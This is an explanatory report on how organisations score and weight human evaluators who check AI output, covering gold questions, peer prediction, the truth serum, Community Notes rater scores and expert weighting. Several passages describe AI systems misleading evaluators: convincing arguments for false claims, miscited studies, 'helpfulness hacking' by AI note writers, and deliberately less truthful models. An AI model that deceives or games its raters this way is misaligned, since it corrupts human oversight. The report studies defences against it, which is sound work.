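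Computer-checked proofs come closest to certainty. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Epoch AI says that checking proofs in ordinary prose is extremely labour-intensive, and uses Lean to score AI systems on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the test, described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI system has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures.

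A person instead has to check whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Other mathematicians had already translated 50 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI had AI systems translate the remaining 18 and warns that those translations may contain errors.

To score evaluators, an organisation could show them mathematical statements that have been proved or disproved in Lean and ask which are true. The false statements need disproofs, because a failed attempt to prove a statement does not show that it is false. A Lean proof shows that a statement is true, but not that a prose argument for it is sound, so an evaluator is right to reject an AI system's faulty argument for a true theorem.

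Questions that computers can check are also a biased sample. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that requiring automatic verification favours problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm. Most of what evaluators judge, such as medical advice or a summary of a report, has no formal statement.

### Scoring evaluators or using the answers directly

An organisation could also use checked answers to train the AI system or to measure how often it is wrong. No experiment seems to have compared these uses with scoring evaluators, but a rough calculation shows what the choice depends on.

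Suppose 50 candidates each judge the same 100 checked claims, and the organisation gives the best five a total of 10,000 unchecked claims. Based on the earlier example, their accuracy would be about 82 percent instead of 75, which means roughly 660 more correct verdicts. Using the 100 checked answers as training labels instead would have replaced about 25 wrong labels with right ones.

Scoring does well here because all 50 people can be tested on the same 100 checked answers. The main expense is their time. At 11 minutes each and $16 an hour, 5,000 trial verdicts would cost about $15,000. The advantage also depends on having a large amount of unchecked work and on skill carrying over to it. If transfer is 0.5, the gain falls to 330 correct verdicts. If true accuracy varies by only 1 point between evaluators, the gain is about 40, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

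An organisation can use the same set of questions to test the AI system and score evaluators. The answer key shows which of the system's answers are wrong, and the evaluators then judge those answers without seeing the key. If the organisation also trains the system on these questions, the system will learn the answers and stop making the mistakes that evaluators need to practise on. It makes sense to run the test first, because it shows whether the system makes enough natural errors to score evaluators. With 1,000 checked answers, an organisation can measure a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

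Gold questions bring a similar trade-off into daily work, because time spent on a question with a known answer produces nothing new. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for people who estimate quantities such as prices. Each person may have a constant bias, which the organisation measures on k gold questions and then subtracts. If r people answer each real question and σ² is the variance of their random errors, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

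(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

More gold questions reduce the second factor, but they leave time for fewer real answers, which reduces r. The best number of gold questions, k, is close to the square root of the total number of questions each person can answer. By the exact formula, someone who answers 100 questions should get 9 gold ones, and someone who answers 400 should get 19. If people also differ in how erratic they are, the 9 rises to about 15.

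These numbers are far below the 300 in the earlier example because Liu and colleagues keep everyone and average their answers, so errors in measuring different people's biases partly cancel out. An organisation deciding which individuals to keep can't rely on this, because it has to judge each person separately.

### Adapting the test to the person

Organisations often use a fixed share of gold questions. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, report that 10 to 30 percent is typical on crowdsourcing platforms, which distribute small tasks to many online workers. They compared adaptive testing with a rule that gives everyone seven gold questions and dismisses anyone who gets more than one wrong.

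The simple rule makes many mistakes. It would dismiss 28 percent of workers who are right 85 percent of the time and keep 16 percent of those who are right only 60 percent of the time.

The adaptive program keeps a running estimate of the chance that a worker is skilful. Before each question, it chooses whether to test the worker again, assign real work, or replace the worker. In simulations, it tested new workers heavily, then made about one question in six a gold question, with more tests after a wrong answer.

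Bragg and colleagues replayed three sets of recorded answers from workers who matched phrases to Wikipedia entries. They scored each policy with a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones, set so that only workers above 85 percent accuracy were worth employing. The adaptive program had its largest advantage in a set where some inaccurate workers had answered many questions. There it earned 111 percent more reward than the simple rule, and the accuracy of the collected answers rose from 87.5 to 90.8 percent. In another set, where weak workers tended to leave on their own, the advantage was 35 percent. The program helped mainly by removing poor workers, which is easier than finding the best ones.

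An organisation can also match the difficulty of the questions to each person. According to the item response model that allows for guessing, a two-option question is most informative when the person has about an 81 percent chance of getting it right. A question with a 97 percent chance provides less than a third as much information, and one with a 55 percent chance less than a tenth. Matching questions this way could shorten a test considerably if enough people have already answered each question to establish its difficulty.

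Tailoring the test to each person may add little once the organisation has chosen good questions. Merkle and colleagues used cognitive tests to identify good forecasters. Scores on the full set, which took 103 minutes, had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. For a 17-minute subset, the correlation was 0.61, though this may be slightly too high because they chose the subset using data from the same 170 people. Their adaptive procedure gave nearly everyone the tests in a similar order, so a fixed order would have done almost as well. Most of the tests also distinguished better among weak forecasters than among strong ones, so an organisation could use them to rule people out quickly but would need a longer record to find the best forecasters.

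## Can evaluators be scored when the right answer is unknown?

Gold questions, benchmarks and expert panels depend on known answers. When nobody has checked a set of claims, an organisation can only compare its evaluators with one another. If most evaluators are usually right and make mistakes independently, one who agrees with the others more often is probably more accurate. Several scoring methods refine this idea, and each relies on an assumption about how evaluators' mistakes are related.

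### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three people judge the same long list of true-or-false claims, and nobody knows the answers. The first person agrees with each of the other two on 58 percent of the claims, and those two agree with each other on 52 percent. If the three err independently, and are as accurate on true claims as on false ones, these numbers are enough to work out how accurate each of them is. Two people with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

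agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each of the three pairs gives one equation, and one solution is that the first person is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. Accuracies of 10, 40 and 40 percent fit equally well, so the method also has to assume that people are right more often than wrong.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979. It handles any number of people and labels, and estimates a separate error rate for each kind of claim. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace a line of later methods back to it. The calculation starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

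1. Estimate each person's error rates from the current answers. If a claim currently has an 80 percent chance of being false, anyone who called it false gets credit for 0.8 of a correct verdict.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. As an example of the second step, suppose that the person with 90 percent accuracy calls a claim false, the two with 60 percent call it true, and the claim was equally likely to be either. The odds that it is false are

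(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

The claim is therefore 80 percent likely to be false, even though most of the votes say otherwise.

The method can score weaker evaluators above better ones when people make the same mistakes. Suppose the two weaker evaluators are misled by the same arguments, so they always give the same verdict, but each is still right 60 percent of the time. They now agree with each other on every claim and with the best evaluator on 58 percent. The same equations then give the two weaker evaluators an accuracy of 100 percent and the best one 58 percent.

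### Scoring against the crowd's forecast

Proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to probabilities. It scores people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's forecast, which is used in place of the outcome. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the method's main assumption is that the crowd is unbiased, meaning that its errors don't lean in one direction.

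Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, illustrate a version of this with a forecast about finishing a dissertation. The forecaster gives a 15 percent chance of finishing before the end of 2022, and a crowd of experts says 25 percent. The forecaster's Brier score will be 1.445 if the dissertation is finished in time and 0.045 if not. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected score of

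0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

For a yes/no question, if f is the forecaster's probability and c is the crowd's, the expected Brier score calculated from the crowd's probability is 2(f − c)² + 2c(1 − c). The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty uses the same formula, with the forecaster's own belief in place of c. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score here by reporting the crowd's probability.

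Himmelstein and colleagues tested these scores on paid online participants, who forecast events such as the 2020 US election, COVID-19 case numbers and the price of Bitcoin. Among the 175 people who completed all five rounds, average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with average Brier scores based on what happened. Because both averages came from the same questions, the researchers also split 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group, which require no known outcomes, predicted Brier scores on the other almost as well as Brier scores on the first group did. With so few questions, however, even the Brier scores were noisy predictors.

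The method was better at finding bad forecasters than at ranking good ones, and its main benefit was filtering out people who made large errors. A single forecaster with a top proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, but forecasters chosen this way were no more accurate than the full crowd.

Some related methods change what evaluators are compared with. Surrogate scoring uses the crowd's answer as an answer key and tries to correct for its errors. Decision similarity, which suits evaluators who only approve or reject, is the average share of other evaluators who gave the same verdict. An organisation could also compare everyone with a few evaluators who have good records on checked claims, because their answers would be a more reliable substitute for the truth.

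### Asking people to predict each other

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that may never have a known answer. Forecasters try to match the consensus of a group, which can be made up of other people with good track records. They give only one set of estimates, so they can't separately record their own view when it differs from the consensus they expect.

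In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues asked participants to make their own forecast and then predict what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. They report a strong connection between how well participants predicted others' forecasts and how accurate their own were. Participants who recognised that their own forecast was the best of the three also tended to be more accurate.

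All this evidence comes from forecasting, where averaging partly cancels out individual errors on questions such as the price of Bitcoin. An AI system that argues well for a false claim pushes all its readers toward the same error, which averaging their answers does not remove.

### Rewarding answers that carry information

Agreement between evaluators is a poor measure of effort when most claims are true. Suppose 20 percent of claims are false, and a careful evaluator flags 80 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones. Two careful evaluators working independently will agree on 79 percent of claims. Someone who approves everything without reading will agree with a careful evaluator on 76 percent.

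Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, deals with this by rewarding an answer for how much it helps to predict a colleague's answer. In one common version,

score = log₂ P(colleague's answer, given yours) − log₂ P(colleague's answer)

In the example, a careful evaluator flags 24 percent of all claims. When one careful evaluator flags a claim, another has a 57 percent chance of flagging it. If both flag it, each scores log₂(0.57/0.24), or about 1.24. If both approve, each scores only 0.18, because approvals are common, and if they disagree, each scores −0.81. When paired with a careful colleague, a careful evaluator averages 0.12 per claim, while someone who approves everything averages −0.05.

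Evaluators also get the highest expected score here by reporting what they believe. An evaluator who thinks a claim is false expects to score 0.35 by flagging it and −0.38 by approving it. But this depends on everyone having the same beliefs about how often claims are false and how often colleagues notice, and on colleagues responding to the truth of the claim. If they all flag long answers and approve short ones, their verdicts will predict each other perfectly whether or not the claims are true.

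The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If an AI system makes a plausible false claim, 65 of 100 evaluators might call it true and expect 90 percent of the group to agree. The other 35 might call it false but expect 75 percent to call it true, because they can see why people would fall for it. "False" would then be more common than either group predicted, so the method would reward that answer even though most evaluators rejected it.

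On average, the group predicts that about 15 percent will say "false", and in fact 35 percent do. "False" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and the method chooses it over the majority's. To score individuals, it compares the actual share for each answer with the predicted share (a geometric average of everyone's predictions):

answer score = log₂(actual share / predicted share)

This gives 1.34 to each person who said "false" and −0.38 to each person who said "true". A second component rewards accurate predictions of the shares, and the people who said "false" also do better on it.

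Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the method has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. It works when people who know the right answer also know that others will miss it, while the people who miss it expect few others to disagree with them. But it doubles the number of questions each evaluator has to answer.

### Peer prediction among AI systems

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it is given a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the difference in log probability between the two estimates. The separate model never has to judge which answer is right.

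The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters in a way that made it less truthful. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model producing the scores had only 135 million parameters. The usual method, asking an AI judge to grade answers directly, did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

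Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium when all participants share the same background beliefs, so nobody gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and show that a large and varied enough pool of participants can approximately replace it. Such a pool may be hard to assemble if the available models learned from similar data. The theorem also takes each participant's private answer as given, so it supports honestly reporting a mistaken belief as much as a correct one.

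Part of their argument also matters for human evaluators. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-informed answer can help predict badly informed ones. Predicting well-informed answers from a badly informed one is much harder. Evaluators can convey this information in a written explanation but not in a bare "true" or "false".

### Raters' records in Community Notes

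Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, scores a very large number of human evaluators without an answer key. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees:

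rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n

Here μ is the overall average and h_u is how generous rater u is. The product f_u g_n measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term explains most of its support and i_n stays low. X shows notes whose i_n reaches about 0.4, labels those below −0.05 "Not Helpful", and leaves the rest undecided.

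The final label then becomes the answer key for the raters. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, whose details may since have changed, a rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of ratings that count, s is how many of them matched the note's final label, and h is the number of highly abusive notes that the rater called helpful. A rating counts only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, in most cases, before the note received a label. This stops people from copying a known result. Someone who matched the label on 30 of 40 notes scores 0.75. If that person had also called one abusive note helpful, the score would be 0.5.

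The algorithm runs twice, and the second run leaves out raters who score below 0.66. This selects raters by score but does not weight them by it, since the remaining raters all count equally once the algorithm has adjusted for viewpoint. New contributors must also build a record before they can write notes. They earn points when their ratings match the final label, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that they need five.

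It is unclear how much the filter helps. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), raters' polarisation and differences in generosity caused much the same pattern of errors with the filter on or off.

Goyal and colleagues propose weighting raters instead of giving them equal influence. Their model multiplies each note's quality by a number for each rater. This number is high when the rater's verdicts, adjusted for viewpoint, rise and fall with the notes' estimated quality. They fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. A rater at the 1st percentile would have 0.48 times the normal influence, and one at the 99th percentile would have 1.45 times.

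These differences between raters are partly stable. Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings into random halves and found that a simple measure of how closely people tracked quality had a correlation of 0.41 between the halves. The correlation was 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. With the new weights, the model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the model's own later estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that the test would not detect a model that was consistently wrong.

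### Do raters start to follow the majority?

Scoring people by agreement may also change how they rate. Community Notes introduced agreement-based points in September 2022, and Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a note's fit with their viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

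The researchers see this as strategic conformity. But ratings would also depend less on viewpoint if raters had become fairer, as the platform wanted. Greater fairness is a weaker explanation for the retreat from controversial notes. Other things were changing too. The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The evidence is suggestive, but without an independent measure of which notes were accurate, nobody can tell whether the minority raters were abandoning good judgements or bad ones.

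Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable they are. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each rater's ratings differ from the model's predictions for them, and gives more weight to raters who differ less. A rater who reliably dissents from one viewpoint keeps their influence because the model predicts the dissent. This weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by about 6 percent. Goyal and colleagues object to methods of this kind because a partisan who always votes the same way is very predictable, but their votes provide no information about quality.

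### When AI systems write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included X employees, proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them, and training the AI on those ratings. The paper warned that an AI trained this way could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, which it called "helpfulness hacking", and that too many notes could overwhelm the volunteers.

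X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those that earned the Helpful label. Its notes used only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after three ratings. The number of Helpful notes per day from AI and human writers combined had grown by 86 percent by September 2026.

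Ratings now shape these notes at every stage. X trained one of the writing models on what people had found helpful, and another model predicts how raters will respond and rejects weak drafts. An AI writer whose notes do well is also allowed to publish more. Its daily limit depends on its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by its total notes. A result of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

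So the AI writers aim for the same consensus that is used to score the raters. This is harmless as long as raters find notes helpful because they are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate, but those notes predate any written by AI systems. In their own study, Miller and colleagues measured how people rated the AI notes, not whether the notes were true.

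Raters' responses were more mixed in an independent field test, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The Helpful label went to 13 percent of the AI writer's notes and 18 percent of human notes, and the Not Helpful label went to 1 percent of the AI notes and 4 percent of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which makes either label harder to reach.

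Early deletion could also make raters' records less informative. Under the documented rule, a rating counts only if the note ends up as Helpful or Not Helpful. If the AI writer withdraws a bad note before it gets either status, the raters who spotted the problem may get no credit.

### One evaluator against a shared mistake

Suppose an AI system supports a false claim by citing a real study that found something else. Nineteen evaluators check only that the study exists and give the claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The twentieth, Mara, reads the study and gives it 10 percent. She also expects the other 19 to believe the claim. The table shows how each method would score the evaluators on this claim. The peer prediction row uses the rates from the earlier example, with Mara flagging the claim and the others approving it. The truth serum rows show only the answer score.

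| Method | Mara | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score with the true answer (lower is better) | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Proxy score, squared distance from the crowd (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.003 |
| Peer prediction, average (higher is better) | −0.81 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian truth serum, others expect 1% dissent (higher is better) | 2.21 | −0.06 |
| Bayesian truth serum, others expect 10% dissent (higher is better) | −0.95 | 0.07 |

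Proxy scoring, simple peer prediction and the Dawid–Skene model all penalise Mara for being right. The Dawid–Skene model treats the other 19 verdicts as independent evidence, so if it estimates everyone's accuracy at 75 percent, the odds against her are about 390 million to one. Raising her estimated accuracy to 99 percent would still leave odds of nearly 12 million to one.

The truth serum rewards a lone dissenter only if the other evaluators are confident enough to expect almost no dissent. Even then, someone who clicked "false" by accident would get the same answer score. If 35 out of 100 evaluators dissent, a few careless answers hardly matter, but if only one does, the score doesn't distinguish insight from an accidental click.

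A single bad score would do little damage to a long record, but the damage adds up when the AI system regularly makes this kind of mistake. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims contain one, that Mara catches all ten and the other evaluators catch none, and that everyone is right on 80 percent of the remaining 90. Mara's true accuracy is 82 percent and everyone else's is 72 percent. The majority will be right on nearly all of the ordinary claims and wrong on the ten, so scoring by agreement with the majority gives Mara 72 percent and the others 82. If 20 of every 100 claims contained such a mistake, Mara's agreement would fall to 64 percent, and a cutoff like the one in Community Notes would exclude her even though she is the most accurate evaluator.

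Allowing for viewpoint, as Community Notes does, protects against mistakes that only one side makes, but not against a false claim that persuades people on both sides. An AI writer that needs support from both sides has a reason to find arguments that persuade everyone. Mara's verdicts go against the consensus on those claims, so Goyal and colleagues' weights would lower her influence. Weighting by predictability would preserve her influence only if the model could predict when she dissents. It could if she always took one side of a familiar dispute, but probably not if she dissents whenever a citation turns out to be wrong.

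Mara fares better under a method that asks for her own answer and a separate prediction of the others' answers. She can say that the claim is false, predict that the others will call it true, and score well on the prediction. Reciprocal scoring would instead push her to call the claim true, unless she expects the reference group to read the study too. A written explanation might help under a method like Qiu and colleagues', since a reader could learn from "the study exists but found something else" both what is wrong with the claim and why others will miss it.

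A more dependable remedy is to find out who was right. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe contribution scores, which measure how much worse the crowd's forecast would be without a particular person, and illustrate them with a similar case of 19 identical forecasters and one who differs. Once the answer is known, we can calculate that without Mara the crowd's Brier score on this claim would worsen from 1.48 to 1.62, while leaving out any one of the others would slightly improve it.

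An organisation that can check only a few claims could use many of its checks on claims where one person disagrees with everyone else. In the example with ten shared mistakes, about five of the 90 ordinary claims would also have a lone dissenter, who would nearly always be wrong. Checking these 15 or so claims out of 100 would therefore uncover all ten mistakes and show that Mara caught them. The organisation should also check some unanimous claims, because nobody dissents when all 20 evaluators make the same mistake.

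## How should the judgements of better and worse evaluators be combined?

A majority vote among people judging the same claim ignores their track records. Giving the better evaluators more weight can improve the decision, but the gain depends on how accurate the records are and whether the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose an odd number of evaluators, n, judge a claim independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

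Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with the size of the group and approaches 100 percent. With evaluators who are right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time.

When each evaluator is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were wrong about 59 percent of the time once the AI system had learned to sound convincing. If every verdict had that chance of being wrong, a majority of 11 readers would be right only about 27 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for one reader.

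Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally able. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that when abilities differ, an extra member can help outvote someone else's mistake, but a weak one lowers the group's average ability. If an evaluator is right 80 percent of the time, adding two colleagues who are each right 70 percent of the time and following the majority raises accuracy to 83 percent, but adding two at 60 percent lowers it to 74 percent.

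### The best weights for independent evaluators

If an organisation knows how accurate its evaluators are, it can do better than a simple majority vote. Suppose one evaluator is right 90 percent of the time and two others 70 percent, and the first disagrees with the other two. Either the first is right and the others are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, or the first is wrong and the others are both right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The first case is more likely, so the organisation should side with the first evaluator.

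The general proof in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same pairing. Every pattern of right and wrong verdicts has an opposite pattern that would split the panel in the same way. A voting rule can be correct for only one of the two, so the best rule always picks the likelier one. With independent evaluators, the probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each evaluator therefore gets the weight

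w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and the side with the larger total wins. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is optimal when the accuracies are known and the errors independent. An evaluator at 50 percent gets a weight of zero.

In the example, the first evaluator's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the first outvotes them. But if the first evaluator's true accuracy is 80 percent, ten points lower than the record shows, the correct weight is 1.39 and the other two should win.

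The simple formula also assumes that true and false claims are equally common, and that people are equally good at recognising both. If only 2 percent of claims are false, the "true" side starts with a lead of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. An evaluator's flag should add ln(H/F) to the "false" side, where H is the evaluator's hit rate and F the false alarm rate. A flag from someone who flags 90 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones adds 2.89. One such flag leaves the claim more likely true than false, but two independent flags make it 87 percent likely to be false.

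### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Many errors in the weights don't change the panel's decisions. With two colleagues at 70 percent, the first evaluator should overrule them both if the first evaluator's own accuracy is above about 84.5 percent. An organisation that estimates this accuracy at 88 percent when it is really 95 will therefore make the same decisions as one that has the correct figure. If the true accuracy is close to 84.5 percent, an error can easily reverse the verdict, but this barely lowers the panel's accuracy because the two sides are about equally likely to be right. Even the ten-point error above lowers it only from 83 to 80 percent.

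*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the estimates of evaluators' accuracy are right on average, the panel will on average be as accurate as the organisation expects. It also proves a fairly tight upper limit on the loss compared with perfect weights. Its numerical examples suggest that overestimating an evaluator usually does more harm than underestimating one, because a highly weighted evaluator sways more decisions. In the three-person example, however, mistaking a true accuracy of 90 percent for 80 does slightly more harm than the opposite mistake.

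The organisation's accuracy ratings are right on average if, for example, the people it rates at 90 percent have an average true accuracy of 90 percent. Raw scores from short records fail this test badly.

The earlier evaluator who got 19 of 20 checked claims right had an estimated accuracy of only 79 percent after shrinkage. Two colleagues on the same panel each got 15 right. Weights based on the raw scores would be 2.94 for the first evaluator and 1.10 for each of the others, so the first would decide every case alone. The panel would then be right 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent under a simple majority vote.

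Using the shrunken score avoids this mistake but leaves the weights almost equal. The top scorer's weight falls to 1.34, while someone who got only 11 of the 20 right would still have a weight of 0.89. On a panel of three with scores in this range, no evaluator could outvote the other two, so the weighted vote would always match the majority vote. When records are short and evaluators are similar, the correct weights are nearly equal. Raw scores create an even bigger problem when someone gets all 20 claims right, because they give that person infinite weight.

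Weights matter more when evaluators really differ in accuracy. If some are right 95 percent of the time and others 60 percent, a moderately long record will be enough to detect the difference, and the best weights will be far apart.

### Choosing a small group

An organisation can choose several good evaluators and let them vote, as a compromise between trusting one top scorer and counting everyone equally. It then only needs to know roughly who belongs in the top group. The table assumes 50 candidates with an average accuracy of 75 percent, a standard deviation of 5 points and independent errors.

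| Who decides | After 20 checked claims each | After 100 checked claims each |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator chosen at random | 75% | 75% |
| The top scorer alone | 80% | 84% |
| Majority of five chosen at random | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of the five top scorers | 93% | 96% |

Five people chosen at random beat the top scorer even after 100 checked claims, so having several votes helps more here than finding the best person. Choosing the five by track record adds another 3 to 6 points.

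Research on group estimates suggests that panels can be small. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) report in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that groups of 5 to 12 people usually capture most of the improvement from combining estimates. They add that one person sometimes beats the group, but that age, experience and reputation among peers rarely predict who will. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in forecasting, who is in the crowd may matter more than how the organiser combines their answers.

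### What weighting achieved in a forecasting tournament

Himmelstein and colleagues tested weights based on track record with data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. For the first of its two seasons, they ranked forecasters by skill estimated from earlier questions and used the ranks as weights for the last 64 questions.

Every weighted average was more accurate than the plain average, by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of the crowd's accuracy score, which is small by the usual conventions. Elaborate estimates of skill improved on a simple one by only 0.06 or 0.07.

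In the first season, adding the best estimate of past accuracy to weights based only on tests and background information improved them by just 0.02 standard deviations. In the second season, among paid workers, track records added more, but how the researchers calculated them no longer made a clear difference. Himmelstein and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from having some valid way to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

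These crowds were large, so averaging had already removed much of the individual error. Averaging removes less error in a panel of three or five, so good weights could help more, but a bad weight would also do more damage.

### Cooke's classical model

Panels of risk experts have the longest practical history of weighting judgements by track record. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for doing this, the "classical model", in the late 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to subjects including nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

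Experts first answer about 10 to 15 calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, they estimate a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 percent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th.

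The calibration score, which Cooke now calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these proportions at least as badly as this one did. With N questions, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range i and pᵢ is the share that should have. Suppose that for one expert, 2 of 10 true values fall outside the 90 percent intervals, one on each side, and the other eight split evenly between the middle ranges. This expert scores about 0.83. Another is overconfident and has 6 of 10 outside, three on each side, which gives a score of about 0.002.

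A second score, for information, rewards narrow intervals. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high as the other expert's, the other expert would still get more than 99 percent of the weight. The model is therefore much closer to selection than the term "performance weighting" suggests.

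### Does the classical model work on new questions?

Performance weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them, so a useful test needs different questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights keep their advantage on such questions, and whether the scoring gives experts a reason to be honest about each quantity. Cooke (2008) replied that the first issue was the most important one Clemen had raised.

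Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions, and tested them on the omitted one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Two later analyses by other researchers applied the same approach to more studies and reached opposite conclusions.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that leaving out one question at a time for testing is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts who put the chance of heads at 80 and 20 percent. If a series of tosses contains equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is left out for testing, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives that tail only a 32 percent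 chance. Leaving out a head causes the same error in reverse.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

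On new questions, the performance-weighted panels scored higher overall than the equally weighted ones because their intervals were much narrower and the overall score multiplies calibration by information. They were slightly less well calibrated, averaging 0.43 on the calibration score compared with 0.54. An organisation that cares mainly about avoiding false certainty might therefore prefer equal weighting.

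Weighting experts by performance improved single best estimates only modestly. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions with equal weights made errors about 32 percent smaller, and combining them with performance weights made errors about 39 percent smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Cooke and colleagues calculated these figures on the same questions used to set the weights, which probably overstates the benefit of weighting.

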